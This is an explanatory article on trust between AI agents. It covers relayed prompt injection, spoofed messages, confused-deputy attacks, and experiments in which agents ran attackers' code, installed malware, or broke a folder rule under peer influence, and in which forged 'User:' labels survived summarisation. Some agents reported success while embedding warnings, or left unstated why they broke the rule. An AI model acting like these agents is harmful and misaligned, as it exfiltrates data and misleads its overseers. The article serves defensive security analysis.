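# Trust between AI agents: spoofed messages, relayed commands and how to limit them

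## What goes wrong when a summarising agent sends commands to an audit agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can cause actions such as sending an email, changing a database record or running a program. Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools, which pass their results to one another as written messages. Trust between AI agents is the question of how far one agent should act on a message that appears to come from another. It matters most where the agents have different powers, because a message from an agent that can do very little can then influence one that can do a great deal.

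Suppose a company buys parts from a few hundred suppliers. A summarising agent reads the suppliers' delivery notes, invoices and support tickets and writes a report. An audit agent then checks the report against the company's own records. It does this through a command line, a text interface that lets a person or program run almost anything on a computer. If the summarising agent reports that a supplier delivered 400 valves in March, the audit agent can search the warehouse log and count the entries to check the figure.

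The weak point in this division is the report that the summarising agent sends to the audit agent. The division otherwise looks prudent, because the summarising agent cannot run anything it reads in strangers' text, or anything else, and the audit agent, which can run things, never opens a stranger's document.

### Models, harnesses and injected text

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on how agents delegate work, describes the cycle. The model receives a body of text, its context, and proposes an action by emitting a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its parameters. The harness, which the paper calls the "execution layer", carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. The harness is the natural place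 to enforce permissions, since every action has to pass through it.

An agent's sequence of tool calls depends on whatever is in its context at run time. *Bounded Agents* counts messages from other agents as untrusted data in that context, along with retrieved documents and tool outputs.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that a model will read, so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. Security people call this version indirect because the candidate had no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote something that the system would later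 read.

In a similar-looking attack on databases, attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers can stop this by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. David C argues that current language models offer no such separation. Instructions and data arrive in the same stream of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can mark out the data, or train a model to give priority to its real instructions, but these measures make a successful injection less likely without ruling it out.

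### One delivery note, from inbox to command line

Suppose a stranger finds the address where suppliers send delivery notes, and sends a mostly ordinary one. Near the end, in a paragraph worded as a handling note, the stranger writes that the figures for this account will not reconcile until the reviewer has run the command that follows. The command would actually copy the company's supplier contracts to a machine outside the company.

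The summarising agent's harness fetches the note and places it in the model's context, below the company's instruction to summarise. The model may leave the strange paragraph out of its report as irrelevant, which would end the attack. But a good summary includes what the reader needs to know, and a requirement addressed to the reviewer looks like it belongs, so the report may well recommend that the audit agent run the command before it checks the figures.

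The report then goes into the context of the audit agent's model, which the company has instructed to verify claims by running commands. The model emits a tool call with the stranger's command as its parameter. The harness confirms that the audit agent has permission to use the command line and runs the command with the agent's credentials. The contracts are sent outside the company, and the log records an authorised agent using an authorised tool. Both harnesses worked as their programmers intended. Models do not always produce the tool call in such cases, but *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) reports experiments in which they did.

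The stranger's text does not have to look like an instruction. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a variant in which one agent takes a value from untrusted data and another agent uses it in a tool call. Here the value might be an invoice number that the audit agent pastes into a search command. If the "number" contains characters with a special meaning on the command line, the command does something other than the intended search. Splitting the work also removes a check, because the agent that runs the command lacks the context in which the value would have looked strange. Nguyen and colleagues drafted their threat list with a generative model before experts reviewed it, so this variant is better read as a plausible mechanism than as a record of attacks.

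### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It had permission to write to the system directory where it was installed, so that it could keep statistics on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers had no permission to write there, but they could name a file to receive optional debugging output from the compiler.

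UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes an attack that uses a compiler. A customer tells the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system checks that the compiler may write to that file, and the debugging output replaces the bills. The compiler is the deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Its authority comes from both the customer and the company, and the operating system's check does not distinguish between the two.

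The audit agent is in the same position as the compiler. The line in the report corresponds to the file name, and the agent's permission to use the command line corresponds to the compiler's permission to write to the billing file. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) draw the same parallel in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* for any agent that retrieves, summarises and forwards untrusted content to a more privileged one. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the failure occurs only if the receiving agent treats the upstream request as authorised.

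The comparison makes the newer system look safer than it is, because programmers can repair a classical confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume some confusion will remain and limit the harm it can cause.

### Three routes to the same command

The planted delivery note is only one way for the stranger's command to reach the audit agent.

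An outsider might skip the documents and forge the report. This is called spoofing, which means making a message appear to come from a sender who did not write it. The outsider finds the channel on which the audit agent receives reports and posts a message there under the summarising agent's name. If the audit agent's harness accepts the name without checking it, the model receives what looks like a normal report. The summarising agent played no part in this, so its logs will contain no trace of the forgery. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four allied countries, warns that spoofed messages between agents could allow command injection.

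The delivery note was a different kind of attack, a relayed injection. The summarising agent wrote and sent the report itself, but the command in it came from a stranger.

The summarising agent may also be the source of the problem itself, either because an attacker controls it or because it has made a mistake. An attacker might have rewritten its instructions, poisoned its stored memory or replaced a tool it relies on. An agent that acts on an injected delivery note is also briefly under an attacker's control, but removing the note ends that control unless something from it remains in the agent's memory. A compromised agent will keep sending bad reports even about clean documents, so removing the suspect document is a practical way to tell the cases apart.

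*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes a similar separation in its list of threats. One entry covers an agent steered by injected content: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Separate entries cover a sub-agent that an attacker has taken over and the theft of credentials. Credential theft deserves its own entry because a thief with the summarising agent's credentials can spoof its messages well enough to pass a check on the sender.

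An agent's mistake can lead other agents to do damage even when there is no attacker. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a detection agent that misreads harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack. Other defence agents trust the alert and start shutting systems down. A similar mistake can happen in the purchasing department. A supplier mentions in a ticket that it has deleted some duplicate invoices from its own system, the summarising agent reports this as a deletion that still needs to be done, and the audit agent deletes the company's copies.

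By the time any of these messages reaches the audit agent's model, the text in its context may be word for word the same.

### What the receiver would need to know

People often confuse authentication, which establishes who sent a request, with authorisation, which determines what that sender or message is allowed to cause. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing a request came from a particular agent does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a given person or task.

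*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which authentication succeeds but authorisation fails. An employee logs in properly and asks an agent for every salary in the company. The employee has no right to see the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent checks only its own access rights, it hands over the salaries. The audit agent is in a worse position because the stranger who wrote the delivery note never logged in, so it has no user whose rights it can check unless somebody kept track of where the text came from.

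For each incoming message, the audit agent's designers need a way to check who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, where its content originated, and what it is allowed to trigger. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) gives a similar set of checks and describes communication between agents as inherently fragile when they cannot verify provenance, integrity and access rights. How useful each check is depends on the route the message takes.

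| Question | Spoofed report | Relayed injection | Compromised or mistaken summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Stops it, unless the forger holds stolen credentials | No help: the sender is genuine | No help: the sender is genuine |
| Was it altered on the way? | Stops an outsider from editing a genuine report | No help: the command was there when the report left | No help, for the same reason |
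| Where did its content originate? | Helps if the forger cannot also forge the record of origin | Stops it, if the record survives summarising and the harness acts on it | Can expose a command that no trusted source supplied, if something outside the summariser keeps the record |
| What may it cause? | Blocks any command outside the limits | Blocks any command outside the limits | Blocks any command outside the limits |

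A digital signature can confirm both who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The summarising agent's harness computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and any later change to the message makes the signature invalid. In the delivery note example, the signature is rightly valid, because the summarising agent wrote the report and nobody changed it afterwards. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission", using provenance to mean the signer, not the origin of the content. Zhang (2026) similarly notes in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secure*, an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not a standard), that encrypted connections protect a message in transit but do not keep its meaning and context intact across several agents.

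Origin is harder because it requires a record that ordinary messaging does not keep. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two maps of a system and checking both whenever an agent calls a tool. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other shows where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. Here, the authority map shows that the company allowed the audit agent to use the command line, but the content map traces the command to an outside delivery note, which nobody authorised to start programs.

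Limiting what a message can cause works however the message arrives, even if the sender is spoofed or the record of its origin is lost. For example, a harness that only runs searches of the warehouse log will not copy the contracts, no matter who asks. But this limit does not prevent a false delivery figure in the report, or harm done with the permitted commands. It may also block checks that the audit agent needs, since the company gave the agent a command line because it could not list every check in advance.

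### OWASP's category for insecure messages between agents

The usual reference for these risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which OWASP, an organisation known for ranking software security risks, published on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines entry ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", as the situation in which messages between agents "can be spoofed, altered, or replayed". He attributes this to agents exchanging plans and results over internal channels without checking the sender or the integrity of the message. In his example, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a real one's description, the other agents accept it as a peer, and the attacker intercepts or changes privileged instructions.

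Checking the sender addresses spoofing, and checking integrity addresses alteration. Neither check catches replay, where someone resends an old message, because a genuine report from last month still comes from the right sender and is unaltered. The receiver also needs some sign that the message is new.

Relayed injection fits ASI07 less well. An overview slide in the same deck, labelled "Release Candidate", includes missing "semantic validation" among the causes, which could be read broadly enough to cover a report containing a stranger's command. But Sotiropoulos lists output from other agents as a way to deliver hidden goals under ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack). The false alarm in the network comes under ASI08 (Cascading Failures), and running the planted command would count as ASI05 (Unexpected Code Execution). A company that addressed only ASI07 could sign every message between its agents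 and still be vulnerable to the delivery note attack.

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the statement that accompanied the list's release, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present these as risks that early adopters have already met. They write that spoofed messages between agents have misdirected "entire clusters". They name a specific incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI07.

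## Why does an agent run a command from a peer that it would refuse from a user?

The stranger's delivery note does damage only if the audit agent's model turns a line of the report into a tool call. Developers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests, and many models refuse when a user asks outright for malicious code. In some experiments, the same models ran such code when the request came through another agent. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "peer-trust blind spot", in which the receiving agent runs the command because it treats messages from peers as trustworthy.

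Extra trust in peers is at best a partial explanation. Passing through another agent often changes a command's wording, its place in the model's context and the task it seems to serve. Any of these changes can make a refusal less likely, even in a model that gives other agents no extra trust. This matters to whoever designs the audit agent, because an instruction to distrust peers addresses only one of the possible causes.

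### A false error message that ends at the command line

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, by three researchers at Cornell Tech, tests an attack that starts with a harmless request. A user asks a multi-agent system to show the contents of a file. The orchestrator, the agent that divides up the task and decides which agent acts next, passes the request to a file-reading agent, which opens the file.

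The attacker begins the file with what looks like an error message. According to this message, access is denied, and the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program. Malicious code follows. The file-reading agent returns all of this as its result, so the orchestrator sees what appears to be an error and a way around it, and tells a code-running agent to run the file. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer through which the attacker can type commands on it.

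The attack depends on orchestrators reading error messages and status reports to decide what to do next. A system that ignored these messages could not recover from real errors.

The researchers tried the attack on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems. They tested three of AutoGen's ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector uses an orchestrator without the record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. In the main web version of the attack, a web page contained an instruction to download a second file, which carried the attack. The researchers varied the error message and the wording of the user's request, and ran each combination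 ten times.

With GPT-4o, the malicious code ran in these shares of the trials:

| System | Attack through a web page | Attack through a local file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 97% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 95% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 87% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 68% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 8% |

In MetaGPT, the same model's figure fell from 90% to 8% when the attack came from a local file, so these results describe a model inside a particular harness and are limited evidence about the model alone. The paper also gives averages over all models, 45–64% for the web attack. Most of these are lower than the simple means of its per-model figures (for Round-Robin, 58% against about 77%), so the per-model figures are safer to quote.

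For comparison, the researchers asked the systems directly to carry out the malicious action. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran the code. GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of the time and ran the code in 6% of trials. The Gemini models never refused, and ran the code in about 40% of trials. So only the OpenAI models showed the pattern of refusing a user but obeying a peer.

Even for GPT-4o, the two requests differed in more than their sender. The direct request named a malicious act, whereas the code-running agent was asked to run a file so that the user could read it. A person might well refuse the first request and agree to the second, whoever was asking.

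The researchers also tried three older prompt injection templates, which almost never worked. They conclude that their attack is of a different kind because it targets the choice of the next agent, but it is still a prompt injection by the usual definition. The older templates' low success rate does not show that the systems resisted prompt injection in general.

In some runs an agent identified the danger and the system ran the code anyway. One Crew AI orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It made a dummy file to practise on, found that this was not what the user wanted, and then ran the attacker's file. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, adding a comment that it was dangerous and that nobody should execute it. The code-running agent executed it. In several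 other runs the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

In one run, the user's task contained no attack. The researchers asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in a directory that also held several attack files. The system described the file, then explored the directory, found one of the attack files and ran it.

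### How a stranger's command becomes an assigned task

In one of the Crew AI transcripts, the planted error message claimed that only the code-running agent could open the file. The manager agent later wrote a task telling the code-running agent to run the file, and added as background that the command was "necessary for reading the content". The code-running agent therefore received the attacker's claim from its manager, as part of its job.

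Because instructions and data reach the model in one stream, it can only go by labels, layout and phrasing in deciding which parts to follow. A task from an orchestrator usually arrives with all the marks of a legitimate instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the normal arrangement as one in which sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independent verification. That is how developers want it to work, since nobody would bother to delegate to an agent that disputed every assignment. (How a summary comes to drop the marks of a stranger's authorship is a subject for the next section.)

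The requester's rank seems to have some effect of its own on whether an agent complies. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent ask another for things that models should decline, and varied which one had higher status. The responding agents complied more often when the requester outranked them. This is modest evidence about shell commands, because the benchmark includes requests as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

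A message can influence a model even more if the model takes it for its own earlier output. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), researchers gave models a disagreeing answer from a peer, then the same text labelled as the model's own previous response. The new label shifted the models towards that answer by 0.75 to 1.3 logits (units of log-odds), which multiplied the odds of adopting it by roughly two to four. A harness that keeps every agent's messages in one shared history without clear labels could cause the same confusion by accident.

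The experiment also tested a peer's conclusion and its reasoning separately. The answer alone moved the receiving model by 0.59 logits, while the reasoning without the final answer moved it by 1.31. If that carries over to commands, a report that explains why the audit agent must run a command would be more dangerous than one that only contains the command. The planted delivery note gave such an explanation, claiming that the figures would not reconcile unless the agent ran the command.

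Agents also seem more likely to miss a hazard that appears during a task. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Many of them carried out harmful actions when the only sign of harm was on the screen. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction reduced harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model. The models could therefore identify the problem, but often failed to do so in the middle of a task. Proprietary models did much less harm, though for three of the five this was partly due to inaction, as they completed only 24–66% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

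### *The Dark Side of LLMs* and its two sets of figures

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the same attack when it came from a user, a document or a peer. They built agents with access to a command line and tried to make them install malware that would give an attacker control of the machine. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models.

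In the first arrangement, the malicious prompt came directly from the user. In the second, the researchers hid it in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and the agent retrieved the document while answering an ordinary question. In the third, which is closest to the purchasing department, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and could call on a second agent that could run commands on the command line.

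The direct prompt succeeded against 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), the document against 15 (83.3%) and the peer against all 18. Llama 4 resisted the direct prompt and the document but not the peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document.

These figures come from the paper's fifth version. The third version covered 17 models and reported very different figures: 41.2% for direct prompts, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for peers. Nguyen and colleagues quoted the older figures in March 2026, after the newer ones had replaced them.

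The extra model cannot explain the change, because adding it could have raised the direct figure to 44.4% at most if the results for the other 17 stayed the same. The more likely cause is that the fifth version counted vulnerable models more generously. The researchers combined two messages with three ways of packaging the malicious command, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six resulting prompts worked. The prompt behind the older figures appears to match one of these six, which was the least effective in direct attacks.

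Six attempts make a large difference. Suppose that each prompt had a 41.2% chance of working on a given model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the six works would be

$$1-(1-0.412)^6 \approx 0.96$$

This is only an illustration, because real attempts on the same model are not independent and 41.2% was a share of models. But it shows roughly how much of the jump to 94.4% could come from counting alone.

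The 100% in the newer version is weaker evidence that models give peers special trust than the old 82.4%, even though it is higher. The peer route now succeeds on only one more model than the direct route, whereas the gap in the old figures was 41 percentage points.

A fairer comparison uses the same prompt in all three arrangements. The most effective of the six prompts overall succeeded in 85.2% of attempts across the arrangements and in every attempt through a peer, which implies an average of about 78% across the user and the document. The 22-point gap is still worth taking seriously, but some of it could be chance because the success rates count only one attempt per model and prompt.

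The design used by Lupinacci and colleagues does not quite isolate trust between agents as the only relevant factor. They argue that it does because the agents had the same internal structure throughout, but the agents' instructions differed. The second agent was told that other agents invoke it "to complete specific operations", while the agent in the direct test was told that user requests can contain commands. Both were also told to work "efficiently and securely", so the difference is small, but it concerns the relationship that the experiment was meant to test.

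When the attack went through a peer, the first agent could also rewrite it. One of the original messages replaced letters with numbers, and both demanded that the agent act without asking permission. An agent relaying such a message might remove these features and pass on a plain technical request. The direct test contained only the attack, whereas the user in the other two tests had also asked a real question. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter would have to give the receiving model the same final text for the same task and change only the name of the sender.

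Five of the models in the direct test identified the prompt as malicious and ran the command anyway. The researchers attribute this to a flaw they call "capability implies permission", in which a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. No peer was involved in those cases, so at least some of the compliance in these systems doesn't depend on peers.

### Separating the sender from the wording

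*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) comes closer to the needed experiment. It takes 30 harmful scenarios and either keeps the original request or "launders" it, rewording it as routine operational work. Some requests go directly to the model, and others go through a pipeline in which a planner passes the task to an executor. A further condition gives the model the planner's output directly. Each percentage below is the share of 90 runs in which the model complied.

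| Condition | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, direct | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded, direct | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output, direct | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Original wording, pipeline | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reworded, pipeline | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Rewording a direct request raised compliance in all four models, by 8 to 21 points. The pipeline made Gemini and DeepSeek more compliant but GPT and Claude less so. With the original wording, Claude complied in only one of its 90 pipeline runs.

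Claude complied with the planner's output in 25.6% of runs when it arrived directly, well above either pipeline figure, so something about the pipeline itself seems to have made Claude more cautious. Gemini complied more often in the pipeline (about 38%) than when the output arrived directly (27.8%). Some models may well defer to other agents, but on this evidence language models do not do so in general.

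The absolute rates deserve less weight than the comparisons, because a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each output complied, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones on only 20 outputs.

Some experiments change only the label on a message, though they test answers and opinions, which are easier to study than commands. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), researchers chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a wrong draft. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no stated source. Without a draft, it switched in 1.6% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern at lower rates. The wrong draft made errors more frequent, but its stated source made no measurable difference.

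Tests of peer influence need a condition without any peer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares an answer stated without a source to the same answer attributed to a named person or a panel of experts. According to its title, most of the apparent conformity occurs even when the answer isn't attributed to anyone.

There is even evidence that models discount other AIs. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a position on a moral question and varied who it was attributed to. GPT-4o committed to the position in 91% of cases when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gaps were much narrower in five newer models, but all five still followed another AI less than they followed themselves. These were moral opinions rather than shell commands, and a model might reasonably discount a stranger's ethics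 while accepting a colleague's technical instructions. Still, if models simply trusted other AIs, we would expect the opposite result.

The harness can also change a model's behaviour when no second agent is involved. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested the same harmful requests on models on their own and inside several scientific agent systems. On its own, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests. It complied with 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent, while STELLA produced no increase. Anyone who compares refusals in a chat window with compliance in a multi-agent system could therefore mistake the effect of the harness for trust between agents.

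### When no agent judges the whole action

When several agents share a task, the information an agent would need to refuse a request is split among them. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) gives an example with a web shopping system. A user asks for help replying to an email and visiting a product link in it. The link leads to an attacker's page that imitates Amazon's login form. One agent handles the email and opens the link. A second, responsible for shopping, sees the login form and asks a third, which holds the passwords, for the user's Amazon password. The third agent fills in the form.

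Each agent's action would have been reasonable if the previous agent's account had been complete. The password agent knew what the password was for but had no reason to connect the request with an unsolicited email. The email agent could have made that connection, but it had no passwords to protect. The purchasing department's summarising and audit agents are divided in the same way.

An agent may be less likely to refuse a task when it can delegate it. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave harmful tasks to a principal agent that could delegate them to a subordinate. When the subordinate had tools, the principal refused outright less often in all six models tested. The tasks ended in a malicious tool call in 65% of cases for DeepSeek, 35% each for GPT and Gemini, and 0% for Claude. Claude's principal also refused less often (33% of cases, down from 71%), but the paper classes all of its delegations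 as safe.

The experiment's results also depend on whether harmful text counts as compliance. The researchers coded the GPT subordinate as fully complying in 49% of cases, but it made a malicious tool call in only 35%. In the remaining compliant cases, it produced harmful text without taking the action. In the example of the company with the supplier contracts, only a tool call would copy anything.

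Protecting every agent separately does not solve the problem of divided judgement. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, with GPT-5.2 doing the planning. All three used CaMeL, a defence in which a model plans an agent's steps as a program, so that outside data should not be able to add new ones. A planted instruction left the plans of the orchestrator and the database agent unchanged, but it added a step to the notification agent's plan that emailed data to the attacker. The paper also finds that CaMeL blocked some attacks that had to take over an individual agent's plan, so protecting single agents still helps.

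### Teammates who change their minds

All the attacks so far contain a request or an instruction, but an experiment by the security company Check Point suggests that a peer may have more influence without making one. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa's article on the research, describes an agent on a finance team that had to complete a report requiring a file from a folder the agent had been told not to open. To obey, the agent had to say that it was blocked and ask for help.

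Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted all the updates so they could run the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, but it did so in 33% of runs in one series and 44% in another.

Direct urging made the agent less likely to comply. The rate fell from 33% to 11% when teammates insisted that somebody had lifted the restriction, to 9% when they argued that opening the folder would do less harm than leaving work unfinished, and to 17% when a teammate asked the agent to return an earlier favour.

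The researchers then had teammates agree to follow the rule and later report that they had reconsidered and opened the file. These teammates gave no reasons and asked for nothing. One reversal raised the rate at which the agent broke the rule from 33% to 48%. In the main series, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, while open advocacy is easier to recognize as pressure. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiment does not test it against others. For example, seeing eight teammates open the folder and carry on working might also suggest that nobody enforces the rule.

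An investigator who read only the agent's log would miss its teammates' influence. The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed its position, but it never gave a teammate as the reason. In about 90% of those cases it gave no reason. In the rest it cited an unverified message claiming that the restriction no longer applied, although much the same claim had made violations rarer when teammates pressed it.

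The experiment used one model, which the article does not name, in one scenario tuned to leave the model undecided. Check Point also sells a product for controlling agents. Opening a forbidden folder also differs from running a stranger's code. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that agents obey whatever a peer tells them. In the purchasing department, a forged note ordering the audit agent to run a command might fail, while a few notes saying that other auditors had already run it might succeed.

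### What the tests on newer models leave out

The Cornell experiments used models from 2024, and *The Dark Side of LLMs* used models from 2025 or earlier. Malla and Siby tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared a single agent with a team on the same tasks, tools and web pages. They found that resistance depended mostly on the model. But for each of their three attacks, the team did much worse than the single agent in at least one combination of model and settings.

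One attack works only against teams of agents. A malicious website prompts the visiting agent to state its role and involve a second agent. Another website then prompts the second agent to hand a task back to the first. The two agents wait for each other, and the run crashes. At baseline, this succeeded in 80% of trials on average against Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, none of which flagged the attack. Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time. Warnings in the agents' instructions cut one model's failure rate from 100% to 8% but helped the others only a little, and making the agents plan their steps in writing did not help.

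That is a large difference between two successive versions of one model, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to what a current audit agent would do. The attack is also quite different from the delivery note, because it stops the system from working without running any of the attacker's code.

None of these experiments gives a 2026 model the same shell command, in the same words and harness, once from a user and once from a peer. A good experiment would also include harmless commands, since an audit agent that refused everything from its peers would pass the safety test but be useless for checking delivery figures. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of an agent's obedience comes from trusting its peers and how much from the command looking like part of the job.

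## How does summarising turn a stranger's text into a trusted instruction?

Summarising can make a stranger's command look like part of the audit agent's job, even when the summarising agent works as intended. A report has to be shorter than its sources, and phrases that name a speaker or limit the use of a fact are easy to cut because the report reads just as well without them. But the audit agent needs those phrases to tell a supplier's claim from a decision by its own company.

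Two invented examples from the purchasing department:

| What the summary loses | Supplier's document | Report to the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | "Our driver tells us your warehouse manager is happy for us to use gate B." | "The warehouse manager has approved deliveries at gate B." |
| The restriction on a fact | "We delivered 400 valves. That count is provisional, so please don't pay against it before Thursday's recount." | "The supplier delivered 400 valves." |

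The gate B report presents a driver's hearsay as a manager's decision. The valve report has the right number but gives the audit agent no reason to wait until Thursday. A more suspicious audit agent would do no better unless it checked the original documents, because the missing words never enter its context.

### How a forged label enters a coding agent's memory

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) measured how information about who wrote what is lost when coding agents summarise their own work. When a long-running agent fills its context, the harness asks a model to summarise the conversation, discards the original and gives the agent the summary as its memory. Developers call this compaction.

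Until compaction, the harness stores the role of each message's author (user, assistant or tool) in a separate field. Some harnesses drop these fields when they prepare the conversation for the summariser. They join all the messages into one string and put a short text label, such as "User:", in front of each. They do not escape labels that already occur inside a message, so that text can still be read as a label. An attacker can therefore begin a line of a web page with "User:". Once the agent has fetched the page and the harness has flattened the conversation into a string, that line looks exactly like one the user typed.

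The attack works best if the summariser is accurate. Part of its job is to record what the user has asked for and permitted, but the text it works from contains a false label. The planted line claimed that the user had already approved a setup command and that the agent could run it without asking. Because the line describes a past decision and contains no instruction, it has little effect while the agent is reading the page.

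Dabirsiaghi planted the same approval in conversations for nine coding harnesses. Each harness prepared the conversation in its own way and used its own summarising prompt, with five runs on each of three frontier models. An approval counted as "laundered" if the summary presented it as the user's and did not indicate that it came from elsewhere. A model judged the summaries, and a model from a different family agreed with it on all 18 in a sample.

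| Harness | How it passes roles to the summariser | Laundered |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Text labels | 15 of 15 each (100%) |
| OpenHands | Text labels | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Cline | Text labels | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate fields | 0 of 15 each (0%) |

The paper calls the treatment of roles the only variable here, which is not quite right, because the harnesses also have different summarising prompts. A separate test isolates the label better. With pi's prompt, the same words were laundered in 87% of runs with the forged label and 6% without it. (Another of the paper's tables gives pi 67–69%, apparently because it pools runs with and without the label.)

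Summaries from harnesses that kept roles separate often included the approval but attributed it to a document. An agent reading such a summary learns what the stranger wrote and can treat it as a stranger's claim.

In pi, the forgery appeared in the summary as the user's approval in every run, whether the conversation was about 2,800 tokens long or about 908,000, close to the model's limit. Repeated summarising rarely changed the outcome either. Over five rounds, the verdict on whether the forgery had been laundered stayed the same in 52 of 54 chains, so once a harness lets the forgery through, later summaries are unlikely to remove it.

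### From a false approval to a running command

Dabirsiaghi tested how often a false approval leads to action by giving pi's summaries to a fresh agent with a command line, in an isolated sandbox where the attacker's command could do no harm. The agent ran the command in 5 of 5 runs when the summaries covered short conversations, and in 2 of 5 when they covered conversations of about 112,000 and 263,000 tokens.

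The other flattening harnesses started from sessions of about 300,000 tokens. With opencode, Cline and Aider, the agent ran the command in 1 of 5 runs each. With OpenHands, it did so in 4 of 5, probably because OpenHands cuts every event to 500 characters, which left its summariser only about 63,000 tokens to read. The paper's figure of roughly 20–40% for full context windows therefore comes from one or two runs out of five in each harness. Without the forged line, no agent in these tests ran the command.

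A genuine approval from the user had the same effect as the forged one, with agents running the command in 5 of 5 runs after short conversations and 2 of 5 after long ones. Agents were therefore not getting better at spotting the forgery as conversations grew. Dabirsiaghi suggests that an approval is less prominent when it is one line in a crowded summary. Agents ran the command more often, in 4 of 5 runs, when the planted line was moved to the end of the session, but in 0 of 5 when it was planted four times. The explanation is plausible, but the samples are tiny, and the same model wrote the summaries, rated the line's prominence and decided whether to run the command.

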